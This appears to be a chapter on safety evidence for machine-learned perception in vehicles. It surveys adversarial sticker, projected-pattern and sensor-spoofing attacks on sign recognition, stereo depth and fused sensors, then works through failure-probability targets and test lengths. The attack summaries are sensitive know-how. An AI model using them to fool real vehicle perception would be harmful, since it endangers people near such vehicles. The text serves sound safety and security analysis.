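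*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. These features interfere with each other, so an attacker can disturb one by changing many unrelated ones. This would explain why adversarial alterations look like noise to a person. In small artificial networks, changing either the amount of superposition or the robustness changed the other.

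*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates how many independent ways images can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to the same class, such as "cat". For small images with 3,072 values, the estimate was about 3,060 for a standard network's classes and about 10 for real photographs of the same classes. A different measure gave at least 500 and about 20. The network therefore classifies an enormous range of images as cats, including some that look like pure noise, and almost any picture is close to one of them.

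Across 18 networks, those that accepted a narrower range of images were harder to fool. This supports the explanation, though training a network to resist attacks might narrow the range as a side effect. In the geometric model that Salvatore and colleagues use to illustrate the idea, the typical distance from a random image to the accepted ones shrinks from about 22 to about 7 as the number of dimensions grows. An attacker who may change each of 3,072 values by up to 8/255 can move an image by only about 1.7. The model gets the trend right but does not by itself explain why such small attacks succeed.

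These accounts imply different remedies. If non-robust features are the cause, engineers must stop networks from learning them and accept some loss of accuracy. If the cause is superposition, a network with more room for its features might be robust without that loss. Salvatore and colleagues think networks will remain easy to fool until they accept about as narrow a range of images as people do. Even the most robust networks the team tested accepted a far wider range.

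*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to join two of the accounts by arguing that training on adversarial examples makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less interference. On an artificial dataset, where the researchers had decided in advance which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. This result makes the mechanism credible, but does not show how much it contributes to the weakness of a detector trained on real photographs. The paper calls the origin of adversarial examples an open area of research. No theory yet predicts how easily an attacker could fool a particular network, so testers have to find out by attacking it.

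### A test of four commercial cars

Most researchers attack networks whose weights are public. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks also work on cars that people can buy (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference). They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, made by leading brands in the United States. Each car read road signs with a camera and displayed them to the driver. One read only stop signs, one read stop signs and speed limits, and two read only speed limits, which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

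Wang and colleagues chose three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers. They prepared each method on two public detectors, since a black-box attacker would not have the cars' own software. Three methods, two detectors and five functions make 30 combinations. They had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public. Their versions fooled research networks 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent in the original papers, so errors in the rebuilt attacks are unlikely to explain the later results.

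They drove each car towards the signs from about 50 metres away at 5 miles an hour, on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They repeated each test three times. The cars read every unaltered sign correctly.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers reported for attacks that transfer to an unknown network. The reported rates also did not predict well which attacks would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, failed against every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 percent, was one of the two that succeeded.

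An attacker who knows which car is vulnerable, and to which sticker, will choose that combination and may succeed nearly every time, so the 6.67 percent average is not the chance that an attack will work. The average indicates that published attacks don't carry over to products very well, but the maker of the vulnerable car should care much more about the two successes.

Three runs are also very few. An attack with a true success rate of 37 percent would succeed three times in a row about 5 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 63 percent would fail three times in a row equally often. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because no combination succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The 84 failures in 90 runs make it implausible that the attacks generally work, but they leave a lot of doubt about any single combination.

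Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and Wang and colleagues tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### From fooling a network to fooling a car

The success rate may be low partly because cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there, and kept it in memory until they had passed its position.

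With such a memory, a single detection is enough for the car to display the sign. An attacker who wants to hide it must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to register a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments, and the attack works independently at each with probability $p$, the chances of success are

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

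If an attack's results at 20 moments are independent, a sticker that hides the sign at 90 percent of moments has probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ of succeeding, because it must work at all 20. A fake sign that works at only 10 percent of moments succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, because it needs to work only once.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the sticker, the sun and the car's path hardly change from one moment to the next. If all 20 moments always had the same outcome, the sticker would succeed 90 percent of the time. Its true success rate is probably between 12 and 90 percent, and only a test of the whole system can narrow that range.

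Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to attacks on research networks, using white-box knowledge and typical road speeds. Averaged over distance, one method hid the stop sign in 56.8 percent of camera images, but its calculated success against a car with memory was only 6.6 percent. The corresponding figures were 47.5 and 5.2 percent for a second method, and 87.1 and 45.1 percent for a third. A fake stop sign from the same paper as the third method had a calculated success of 87.6 percent, but per-image scores would have wrongly ranked it below that method.

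Memory doesn't fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that two attacks defeated had it. The makers keep their software secret, so Wang and colleagues could only suggest other causes. The slow approach may also have helped the cars by giving them more time to detect each sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 miles an hour, but just over 2 seconds at 30 miles an hour.

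Other parts of a driving system can compensate for a component's errors. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an attack can make a detector miss its target more than 70 percent of the time without changing what the vehicle does, because the software also tracks objects over time and plans ahead. An attack's success rate against a component is therefore weak evidence of its effect on the whole system. It can also understate that effect, since the system-level rate may well be higher when the attack creates a phantom object.

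The yard vehicles have the same asymmetry. An attacker has to defeat both the network and the laser scanner for several seconds to hide a person, but a thief who wants to stop a vehicle beside the fence only has to make one sensor detect an object that isn't there. The owner could require several detections in a row before the vehicle brakes, which would make it harder for the thief to stop the vehicle but easier for an attacker to hide a person.

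### Stereo cameras and fused sensors

A recent attack on depth perception needs to succeed only briefly. A stereo camera takes pictures through two lenses side by side, matches points between the pictures, and calculates each point's distance from how far it has shifted. Nearer points shift more. Suppose a trailer 12 metres away shifts by 7 pixels. If the trailer carries stripes that repeat every 3 pixels, the correct match looks only slightly better than a match at 4 pixels, which would put the trailer 21 metres away, or one at 10 pixels, which would put it 8.4 metres away.

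In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues found that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns, without sophisticated machine learning, to control which wrong distance the system calculates. They tested two conventional matching algorithms, three learned depth models, a model that combines stereo with laser data, and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

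*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving program. The researchers used a real vehicle at a controlled test facility, but they demonstrated the attack at speeds up to 40 kilometres an hour only in simulation. The tests establish that the attack can cause needless braking. They provide less evidence about whether it could make a moving car hit an object by making the object look farther away, which would be more dangerous.

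The university also reports that stripes on a fence and other regular patterns can cause the same error by accident, so the weakness affects safety as well as security. The yard's owner could estimate the accidental failure rate by counting how often fences and slatted trailers appear in the operational profile, but that rate would not measure how often an attacker might exploit the same flaw.

Engineers often propose adding another kind of sensor as a defence. Combining data from different sensors is called *sensor fusion*. In *early fusion* the system merges the data before detecting objects, and in *late fusion* it detects objects with each sensor separately and compares the results. Khan and colleagues found only 7 papers on attacks against fused systems, and some of those attacks disturbed only one sensor. They also found that papers recommending fusion as a defence gave no evidence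 that it would stop the attack in question.

To show that fusion can fail, Khan and colleagues altered recordings from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into the camera image and added a matching cluster of points to the laser data. The detector reported the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

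This is weak evidence about attacks on the road, because nobody fired a laser at a vehicle. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only what would happen if an attacker could produce such signals. They say a real attacker would need a clear line of sight from 10 to 100 metres away, and would have to align the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds and overcome the camera's infrared filter. The experiment also used the PointPillars detector, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as working on laser data alone. If that is right, the pasted picture had no effect, and the experiment shows that a laser-based detector accepts convincing false points but did not test fusion.

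The underlying concern is still reasonable. Khan and colleagues cite experiments in which a single object interfered with camera, laser and radar together, and an attacker could use such an object to cause a common-cause failure deliberately. If a sticker hides a yard worker only from the camera, and the scanner misses 1 person in 100, there is still a 99 percent chance that the vehicle stops. An object that hides the worker from both sensors removes that protection.

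### Aerial and medical images

Similar attacks work on systems other than road vehicles. *ARMOR* (2026) studies software that finds cars in aerial images. The researchers stuck a printed patch to the roof of a real car, and the undefended detector's confidence that a car was there fell to 0.01. This was nearly as low as with a digital patch, even though the printed one was less sharp and depended on daylight. The attacker had the training data and the original model, so the result does not show what someone without them could do. The researchers also tested whether motion blur would spoil the patch, using palm-sized toy cars, and confidence was still only 0.11.

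Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026) warn in *Threats and vulnerabilities* that subtle changes to the pixels of an X-ray could make a diagnostic system overlook a tumour or flag healthy tissue. Because an X-ray reaches the software as a digital file, an attacker inside the hospital's network could change individual pixels without interference from distance or lighting. This makes faint alterations, the hardest kind to achieve on a road, more plausible in medical imaging.

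### Laboratory attacks and real ones

Little is known about how often people attack learned components maliciously. Khan and colleagues' review describes many experiments and no malicious incidents, but it covers academic papers, not police files or company records. An attack may also leave few traces. If someone removes a sticker from a road sign after a crash, investigators may record an ordinary failure to detect the sign.

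Crude interference is probably a more immediate concern for the yard than an optimised adversarial patch. *REVIVE* (2026) deals with vandals who block a vehicle's cameras, and notes that an attacker can make the obstruction look natural. Painting over a lens requires no knowledge of machine learning, and a threat model that lists only adversarial examples would omit it.

Laboratory results can exaggerate the danger. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls its patches "physical" because they are designed to be printable, but nobody printed or photographed one. Its attacks also assume full access to the model. Only 15 of the papers in Khan and colleagues' review include real-world tests, and few of those cover varied weather and light.

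Laboratory results can also understate the danger, because many experiments use one fixed alteration, while a real attacker can observe its effect and change it. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore models an attacker who has a plan for every situation the system might be in. Sun and colleagues' experiment shows a practical version, in which the attacker keeps correcting the picture on the screen until the victim turns.

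For the yard, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds:

$$\text{successful attacks per year} = \text{attempts per year} \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Testers can estimate an attack's chance of success under a stated threat model by staging it on a complete vehicle. The number of attempts depends on people's motives, and testers can't estimate it from a sample of ordinary images. It can also rise suddenly if someone publishes a working attack. Since all 50 vehicles use the same network, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest.

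## Why ask for evidence before deployment, and why in probabilities

The case for demanding probabilistic safety evidence before deployment has five premises:

1. A failure in a critical application can do grave harm.
2. Nobody can rule out errors in a learned component by inspecting it.
3. People can provoke some of these errors.
4. Learning about the errors from accidents puts the cost on people who did not choose the risk.
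5. Whether a risk is tolerable depends partly on how often harm occurs.

The first four reasons support asking for evidence before deployment, and the fifth supports asking for it in probabilities. The first is part of the definition of a critical application, so the argument applies only to such applications. Nobody needs a failure probability for software that recommends films. The other four reasons face objections.

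### Inspection and proof

Some conventional programs are simple enough that they may contain no faults, which software engineers call "possible perfection". Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any learned component for a real task could be perfect, because testers find failures too easily. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, attribute the problem to inferring rules from examples, which always leaves some errors.

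A deterministic proof is better than a probability wherever engineers can get one, because it rules out a failure. For a small program, trying every input amounts to a proof. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, considers software that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which makes $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, possible inputs. At 320 tests a second on each of 32 processor cores, a computer could try them all in under four hours. The logic that triggers the yard vehicle's brakes could be that small, and if so, its makers should test it exhaustively. They cannot test the camera network this way because it has far too many possible inputs.

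Engineers can also prove that a property holds for many inputs at once without testing each one. Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods that bound a network's output could handle up to about 10,000 neurons, while the best networks had millions. Two years later, the National Academies still considered such methods orders of magnitude short of handling current perception models.

Faster methods would help with larger networks, but they would not settle what to prove. Most proofs establish that no small change to the pixels of a particular image alters the network's answer. The National Academies point out that a change in the weather is often not a simple change to pixels. A proof about one photograph of a worker therefore does not show how often the network misses workers in new photographs.

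Proofs can also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. An engineer who relies on a proof still has some doubt about its assumptions and tools.

### Errors that people provoke

Evidence before deployment matters more when a system can be attacked, because an attack that works on one vehicle may work on the whole fleet the same day. Defences are still weak. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public comparison of networks trained to resist attack, was not much above 70 percent.

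Probabilities can also describe the risk from attackers, but a failure rate from ordinary use does not apply because attackers do not choose inputs at random. The success rate of a staged attack does apply. So does a probability calculated over random noise that a vehicle adds to its own images, because the attacker has no control over that noise. The yard's owner therefore needs separate figures for ordinary use and for each threat model. Averaging them would require guessing how many attacks will be attempted, and that guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

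### Learning from accidents

Engineers learn a great deal from accidents and near misses, but the lessons can take a long time. Waymo said it finished deploying its corrective software for encounters with school buses on November 17, 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the software was fully deployed.

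The update may still have helped. If the reports began with the 2025 school year, they cover about three school months before the update and about nine after it, so most incidents would fall after it even if the rate had halved. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so nobody was hurt, but the children getting on and off those buses had not agreed to take part in a trial.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe early release as a transfer of risk, in which people on the road today face more danger so that people on the road later will be safer. Pedestrians, unlike passengers in a driverless taxi, have not chosen to take part. Koopman and Widen also warn that because every car in a fleet has the same software, a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it.

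### The cost of delay

Delay has victims too, namely the people whom human drivers kill while safer cars wait for approval. RAND, a US research organisation, estimated their number with a model of road deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures for the United States:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
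| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | From the start |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

RAND ran the model for 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them.

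A much cruder calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose human drivers would otherwise kill 40,000 people every year, and the automated share of miles grows in a straight line. Then

$$\text{lives saved} = \sum_{\text{years}} 40{,}000 \times \text{automated share of miles} \times \text{reduction in death rate}$$

If the early cars also improve in a straight line from 10 to 90 percent safer by 2035, early release saves about 840,000 lives and late release about 430,000. The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that people would travel more, but the ratio is nearly the same. About 93 percent of the lives saved by early release are saved after the first 15 years, when the cars are already 90 percent safer and have had a 20-year head start in replacing human drivers.

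If the early cars never improved and remained 10 percent safer, early release would save fewer than 100,000 lives, and waiting would be far better. In this calculation, early release saves more lives than waiting only if the cars are on average at least 45 percent safer over all the miles they drive. The argument therefore depends much more on how the cars improve than on how safe they are at release. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, say that their model does not predict the pace of improvement or adoption. Users supply those assumptions and the model calculates the consequences, so agreement among 500 futures does not predict what will happen.

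(Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the work. The assumptions are public, so anyone can test how much they matter.)

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the even bolder possibility of releasing cars that are slightly more dangerous than human drivers so that they improve sooner. In its crude calculation, cars that began 10 percent more dangerous and became 90 percent safer by 2035 would cause about 30 extra deaths in their first 18 months and save hundreds of thousands of lives later. The early deaths are nearly certain, but saving the later lives depends on an improvement that nobody has yet observed.

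Since 2017, evidence has accumulated that such improvement is possible. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million miles, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 81 percent fewer over about 50 million miles. For crashes of all kinds, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a 68 percent reduction. Results varied by city, from a 76 percent reduction in Phoenix to a slight increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people are dying because the public holds machines to a higher standard than human drivers.

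Slotkin's case is strong for Waymo's cars in the cities where they already drive, but it rests on records from hundreds of millions of miles, so it is hardly an argument for doing without evidence. The records also don't cover other companies' cars. Quartz (2026) notes that the data are limited to pre-mapped city streets, so they don't cover roads unlike those either.

Even a rule that allowed release once a car was 10 percent safer than the average human driver would require probabilistic evidence, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached such a threshold. Koopman and Widen give the US average as one death per 74 million miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, average human drivers would have caused about 3.7 deaths and a fleet that was 10 percent safer about 3.3, a difference far too small to detect. The choice of roads used for comparison matters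 more than a 10 percent difference, since the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest.

RAND's modelling is a good argument against demanding near perfection, but it doesn't justify releasing a car without knowing roughly how dangerous it is. Kalra thought the best policy probably lay between the two scenarios, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than a modest delay would.

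### Process or numbers

If the yard's owner will tolerate at most one missed person a year, the vehicles must fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. We cannot tell whether they do without evidence of how often they fail. Kaindl and Kramer make the same point about standards. Risk by definition includes the probability of harm, and engineers already set limits such as a *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous situation.

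Advocates of process-based standards think a sound development process is enough, because developers who specify, review and test with sufficient rigour reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, takes this approach to software, and neither it nor the software part of IEC 61508 requires a failure probability for software. Ashmore favours numbers where engineers can get them, but concedes the best argument for this view, that a great deal of safety-critical software developed this way is in use today.

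Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee extreme reliability, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices implied about a system's reliability. They add that these practices aim to find and remove every fault, so following them is evidence that a program may have no faults, not that its failure rate is below a particular number. Such evidence is useful for a short conventional program but much less useful for a learned component, which almost certainly has errors. A process-based argument is therefore weakest for the component where the yard's owner most needs it. Process still matters, because a careful team is more likely to notice gaps in the data, such as the lack of footage filmed in the rain.

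Kaindl and Kramer propose going further than current practice for ordinary software. Engineers would measure a component's error rate in controlled experiments, calculate an upper bound on its true error rate, and use that bound in the hazard analysis of the whole system. If the result exceeded the tolerable hazard rate, they would add training data and repeat the process. The method is untested, and the bounds available at the time were too high by orders of magnitude. The bounds also assume that the data have the same distribution in training and in use. Kaindl and Kramer admit that adding hand-picked difficult cases can break this assumption.

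Bensalem and colleagues contrast this probabilistic view with a "binary" one, in which engineers establish exactly where a system is safe and operate it only there. They think this may suit simple, predictable systems, but that nobody can establish exactly where a complex system with learned components is safe. They do not expect a network to meet a strict limit alone, so they would pair it with a monitor that rejects inputs unlike those the network has handled correctly. Rejecting every input would make the system perfectly safe but useless, so the monitor must not be too strict.

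Littlewood and Strigini report that some experienced engineers whom they respect consider it infeasible to put a probability on design faults, and see the attempt as a temptation to self-delusion. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists three requirements for a claim based on failure-free running: the software must stay exactly the same throughout, the conditions must match those of future use, and every failure must be certain to be detected. The danger of self-delusion is real, because a single software update or undetected failure can invalidate the claim while the number still looks as exact as before.

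A rough number can nevertheless change a decision. Ashmore gives the example of a system that fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if the software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. C fails with probability 0.00001 and B with probability 0.01. Engineers who simply assume that the software almost never fails will spend their effort on C. If the software's failure probability is really 0.01, and A and B fail independently, the chance that both fail is

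$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

That is ten times the risk from C, so the engineers should improve A or B. This conclusion holds unless the estimate for the software is at least ten times too high.

Littlewood and Strigini add that the dispute over process is about how often each approach would lead to accidents, so it is hard to settle without probabilities. They also think the calculation is useful when it shows little reason for confidence. In their account, aviation authorities demanded a failure rate of one in a billion, recognised that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepted other, insufficient evidence instead. Littlewood and Strigini would rather set a less demanding target openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, than overstate what the technical evidence shows.

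A single number also may not show who gets hurt. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines driverless cars that cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child on a school crossing. Few people would accept that. Koopman therefore wants cars to satisfy several conditions, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group and no unjustified breaches of road rules. This is a good reason to demand a separate probability for each group at risk, though some of the conditions, such as driving without negligence, also need judgement.

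### What a probability ranges over

A statement such as "99 percent safe" is meaningless until its author says what varies. At least six different things can vary, and only some of the resulting probabilities reveal anything about an attacker:

| What varies | Example from the yard | Does it cover an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs met in use | The network misses 0.29 percent of the people whom vehicles meet. | No. The attacker picks the input. |
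| Random disturbances of one input | Of 10,000 random scatterings of dust on one photograph, 9,990 leave the answer unchanged. | No. The attacker looks for one of the other 10. |
| Noise added by the defender | The vehicle makes 1,000 noisy copies of an image, and the network detects a person in 970. | Yes, within limits. It can support a certificate against small alterations. |
| Uncertain model weights | Of 20 networks trained from different random starts, 19 detect the person. | No. One alteration may fool all 20. |
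| The draw of the test sample | At least 95 percent of such test campaigns would give a bound that holds. | Only if the tests include attacks, and then only those attacks. |
| An assessor's belief | An engineer is 90 percent sure that the vehicle fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. | It can, but it is only as good as the engineer's reasons. |

Defensive noise helps against an attacker because the attacker must choose the image before the vehicle draws the noise. A small alteration to the image can change the share of noisy copies in which the network detects a person by only a limited amount, so if that share starts high enough, the majority answer stays the same. Dust on a photograph is also random, but an attacker can replace it with something worse.

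One claim can involve two kinds of probability. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees of the form

$$P(\text{error} \leq \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

In the yard, $\varepsilon$ could be a limit on the share of demands on which a vehicle fails, and $\delta$ the risk that an unlucky test sample gives false assurance. The earlier campaign of 300 meetings without a failure corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Collecting more data can reduce $\delta$ but does not make the vehicle safer.

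### Frequency and degree of belief

A fair die lands on six in one-sixth of rolls, whatever anyone believes about it. This long-run frequency is an *aleatory* probability. An *epistemic* probability expresses what someone can conclude from their evidence. A person who has never seen a particular die might reasonably give a six a one-sixth chance, even if the die is loaded and lands on six half the time.

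The yard vehicle's probability of failure on demand is a frequency, and nobody knows it exactly. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the tests were sound and the vehicle fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The assessor sees a 10 percent chance that the recording software overlooked some failures and that the true figure is 1 in 100. The assessor's probability of a failure on the next demand is then

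$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0019$$

Over the fleet's 10,000 demands a year, this gives an average of 19 failures, but the assessor expects about 10 if the tests were sound and about 100 if they were not. An owner who could tolerate 20 failures a year might approve the fleet because of the average, without realising that there was a 10 percent chance of about 100 failures a year, five times the limit.

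A confidence level does not measure this kind of belief. If ten earlier versions of the vehicle had all failed more than 1 demand in 100, an assessor could reasonably be less than 95 percent sure that the eleventh was better, even after a test without failures had supported that claim at 95 percent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini say that if they rewrote their original paper of the early 1990s, the main change would be to use probabilities for doubts about assumptions and evidence too.

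## Setting a failure target and testing against it

Before anyone can test whether the yard vehicles are safe enough, the owner has to decide how often they may fail. A loaded vehicle that does not stop for a person could easily kill them, so the owner might tolerate one missed person in 100 years of the fleet's work. The fleet meets a person in its path 10,000 times a year, so the tolerable probability of failure on demand is

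$$\frac{1}{100 \times 10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

If 100 people work on foot in the yard, each has about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of meeting a vehicle that fails to stop. Whether that risk is tolerable is a judgement, and the people on foot should have a say in it. A fleet that only just met the target would still have a 26 percent chance of failing to stop for someone at least once in 30 years, and a maker who sold the same vehicles to 100 such yards should expect about one such failure a year.

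### Sharing the target between two channels

Engineers call each separate route from sensing to braking a *channel*. The yard vehicles have two, the network and the laser scanner, and a vehicle drives on only if both miss. If the two channels fail independently, each may miss 1 person in 1,000:

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

These allowances are too high if the channels tend to miss the same people. The calculation also leaves out the brakes, which would need a share of the target.

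The shares need not be equal. The yard's network misses 0.29 percent of people, nearly three times its allowance. The owner could have the network retrained, or compensate with a scanner that misses no more than about 1 person in 2,900.

### Integrity levels and the aviation figure

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, each with a range of tolerable failure rates:

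| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

One in a million would be stricter than level 4 in the middle column, but under the standard that column applies only to functions that have to act no more than once a year. A yard vehicle meets 200 people in 4,000 working hours, or 0.05 an hour, so the hourly column applies. The target becomes $0.000001 \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$ failures per hour, which is level 3. A single channel that misses 1 person in 1,000 would fail $5 \times 10^{-5}$ times per hour, too often even for level 1.

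The standard requires no failure probability for software, so a "level 3" label on the network's software would not be evidence that the network fails that rarely.

Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours, which is 50 times stricter than the yard's hourly figure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is less extravagant than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying about 100 million hours in 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many systems that could cause one. They also mention a processor for urban trains whose required failure rate was below $10^{-12}$ per hour, or one failure in more than 100 million years.

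British nuclear regulators, by contrast, had guidelines at the time that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software failed on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, however good it seemed. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safeguards. The yard's owner is taking a similar approach by setting a target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands for each of two channels, instead of 1 in a million for a single channel.

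### How long a test without failures must be

The earlier example of 300 staged meetings worked from the length of the test to a bound on the failure probability. To plan a test, engineers work in the other direction. A channel with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent demands without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95 percent confidence, that probability must be no more than 0.05, so

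$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$. If testers can stage 12 meetings an hour around the clock, the two targets need very different amounts of work:

| What they test | Target | Demands without a failure | Staged tests | Ordinary work of the fleet |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
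| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days | 4 months |
| Whole vehicle | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 28 years | 300 years |

Testing one channel this way is practical, but testing the whole vehicle is not feasible. Collecting the evidence during ordinary work would also defeat its purpose, because a fleet that only just met the target would miss about three people during those 300 years.

Choosing a lower confidence level would shorten the test. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for components. At that level, the channel test would need only 693 demands, but a channel whose failure probability is right at the limit would pass half the time.

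A test that allows no failures will also often fail systems that meet the target. A channel that misses 1 person in 2,000, twice as good as the target, would get through 2,995 demands without a miss only 22 percent of the time. One that misses 1 in 10,000 would still fail about one test in four. To have a reasonable chance of showing that a channel meets the target, its makers therefore need to build it about ten times better than the target.

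### After the first failure

Now suppose the scanner misses one dummy in 2,995 meetings. Testers can find the new bound by asking which value of $p$ would give no more than one failure with probability 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

The solution is about $4.74/n$ instead of $3/n$, so the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. To support the original bound, a test that allowed for one failure from the start would need 4,742 demands, and a test that allowed for two failures would need about 6,300.

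The testers must decide before the test how many failures to allow. If they plan for 2,995 demands and extend the test to 4,742 only when they see a failure, a channel right at the limit gets two chances to pass. It passes the first stage 5 percent of the time and passes the extended test with a single early failure another 2.6 percent of the time, so the true confidence is about 92 percent.

After a failure, engineers will usually want to fix the cause and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious rule that Littlewood and Wright published in 1997. Testers count both the failure and the earlier successes, and assume that the fix changed nothing. In one version of the rule, the software needs 4,602 demands if it never fails, 9,229 in total if it fails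 once and 13,855 if it fails twice. Each failure therefore adds slightly more demands than the 4,602 that a fresh start would require.

This caution makes sense because a repair can make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and retraining a network to detect crouching workers changes weights that also help it detect everyone else. Successes recorded before the retraining came from a network with different weights, so they are not full evidence for the retrained component, and the safest course is to require a complete new run as well.

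### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what a direct test would involve for the strictest requirements. At NASA's Langley Research Center, they considered a system that may fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour mission. This is $10^{-10}$ per hour, so on average the first failure comes after $10^{10}$ hours:

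| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

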